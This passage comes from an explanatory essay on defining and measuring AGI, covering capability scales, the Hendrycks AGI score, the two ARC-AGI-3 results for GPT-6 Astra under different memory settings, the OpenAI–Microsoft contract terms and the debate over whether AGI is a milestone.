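Toner also recommends referring to vivid events, such as humanity's energy output growing tenfold every year. Anybody could check whether that had happened, but only after the transformation was well under way, so it is more useful for explaining how large a change someone expects than for warning of it. For people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, she suggests "superintelligence", which is also vague but still describes something far from today's AI. One reader doubted that this would last, because they thought people with something to gain were already stretching the definition of superintelligence, as they had with AGI.

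### Measuring progress on a scale

Researchers can measure how far AI has come instead of asking whether AGI has arrived. Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for this in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance against that of people with the relevant skill, and separately classify the system as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level in 2023 |
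|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

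Morris and colleagues place a general system at a level only if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, notes that they classified the chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI", because the chatbots could attempt almost anything but were worse than the median skilled person at most of it. The next level, "competent AGI", is closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

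Autonomy is a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that acts on its own. Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. For example, a hospital might use an expert-level system only as an adviser. OpenAI's charter combines ability and autonomy by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a very capable AI that people closely controlled might not count.

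With these levels, a forecaster can give several dates, and a reader can see which level a claim refers to. But a level means little unless the reader also knows whether it describes narrow or general AI. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*, a report on a 2024 talk by Legg, put the models of the time at level 3 (expert) as narrow AI. The DeepMind paper had put similar models at level 1 as general AI. Quoting only "level 3" from the report would greatly overstate what those models could do.

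The scale also leaves open which tasks to count, because Morris and colleagues did not list them. An AI could meet the "most" criterion while being superhuman at mathematics and very poor at a large minority of other tasks. So people could argue about whether Astra is a competent AGI for much the same reasons that they argue about whether it is AGI.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues did specify the tasks, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what this covers, they used a leading theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, which psychologists already test in people. Their ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving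 them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points out of 100.

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. At that pace of 30 points in 29 months, a model would reach 100 in early 2029, around when Hassabis expects AGI. But some points are harder to gain than others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but both models got none for storing long-term memories. The 2029 date depends on developers improving long-term memory storage as steadily as they improved other abilities, although they had made no measurable progress on it.

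Averaging can hide a missing ability. An AI that equalled an educated adult at everything except storing memories would score 90, yet it could not remember what a colleague had explained the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost this example, comparing the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores. A forecaster who cares about the missing ability could instead use the lowest of the ten scores, by which GPT-5 was no closer to AGI than GPT-4.

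The scoring also gives no credit for ability beyond the human level. Since GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, the models that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher there. That makes sense for testing whether AI has a person's range of abilities, but it makes a score of 60 or 70 a poor guide to how powerful or dangerous an AI is.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a weakness without fixing it, for example by giving a model so much text to read at once that it seems to remember. Brockman would accept a system that keeps good enough notes. This disagreement about memory affects the score on one of the most closely watched tests of 2026.

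### One test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet started. The test puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve nearly all of the games. OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000.

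Both set-ups used the same model but differed in what it could remember. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward any notes it saves. OpenAI's set-up also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that it changed two settings to better match real use, and that the changes were not aimed at this test.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the settings five weeks before. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other condenses earlier material when a session grows too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings enabled.

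| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had made this mistake. It points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in one generation.

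Both set-ups are defensible. The standard one is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions. OpenAI's is closer to how people use Astra, and to how people take such tests, since a person remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it worked about 3.7 times as fast with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result from then on.

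A forecaster needs to know which set-up a question uses. Suppose somebody had asked in August whether any AI would score 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. On 3 September the answer would have been yes with one set-up and no with the other. The test material matters as well. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that in August Nvidia got 100 per cent with its own system on the 25 public games, whereas ARC Prize's score for Astra comes from a semi-private set, which developers have less opportunity to prepare for.

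Even the higher score would not have settled whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", partly because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Chollet's test was always meant to show that AI lacks something people have, so an AI that passes it may still lack something else.

### When money depends on the definition

For several years, payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, depended on when AGI arrived. Their 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches, an opinion newsletter. Deciding whether a system met that definition would have required predicting its future profits.

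The companies changed the terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Several rights depended on the verdict or on AGI's arrival:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service would be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.
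- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An independent panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict, but Microsoft did not say in its announcement which definition the panel would apply. METR's guide lists another possible definition, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who linked AGI to 10 per cent growth in the world economy. A panel that used Nadella's standard might have kept the payments going for decades, while one that shared Brockman's view could have ended them in September 2026.

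By then the contract no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived, because the companies had replaced that hard-to-define condition with fixed dates. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 but lost its exclusive rights. The word AGI does not appear in the announcement.

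Had Brockman made his remark in January, before this change, it would have looked like the first step towards ending the payments. In September it no longer served that purpose, which removed one reason to distrust it. But it also committed OpenAI to nothing, since no panel would examine it. OpenAI still had other financial interests, having confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

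### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The announcement changed little, which fits the argument Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They argue that AI will not have sudden economic or military effects when it reaches a particular level of ability. Everyone who saw the first atomic bomb test knew that the bomb worked, and it mattered at once. An AI's effects, by contrast, depend on how companies and governments use it, which takes years to work out. On their view, nobody, including a system's developers, can know on the day of its release whether it outperforms people at most valuable work, though historians might later be able to date AGI.

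Brockman partly concedes this when he predicts what people will say in a couple of years, because he also expects the verdict to come in hindsight. But he thinks they will be able to identify a moment when AGI arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where AI can have large effects without spreading through the economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so none of the delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors would apply. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that METR's estimate supports them, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while still working mainly as an assistant, so the effect seems to grow with ability rather than begin at a threshold. But gradual growth can still be fast. In the simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model, research speeds up more between 60 and 80 per cent automation than it does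 up to 60 per cent.

Cybersecurity is a second exception, and it has already occurred. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Someone with that ability can do damage immediately, even if ordinary firms adopt AI slowly. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI took these steps because of one ability and did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI.
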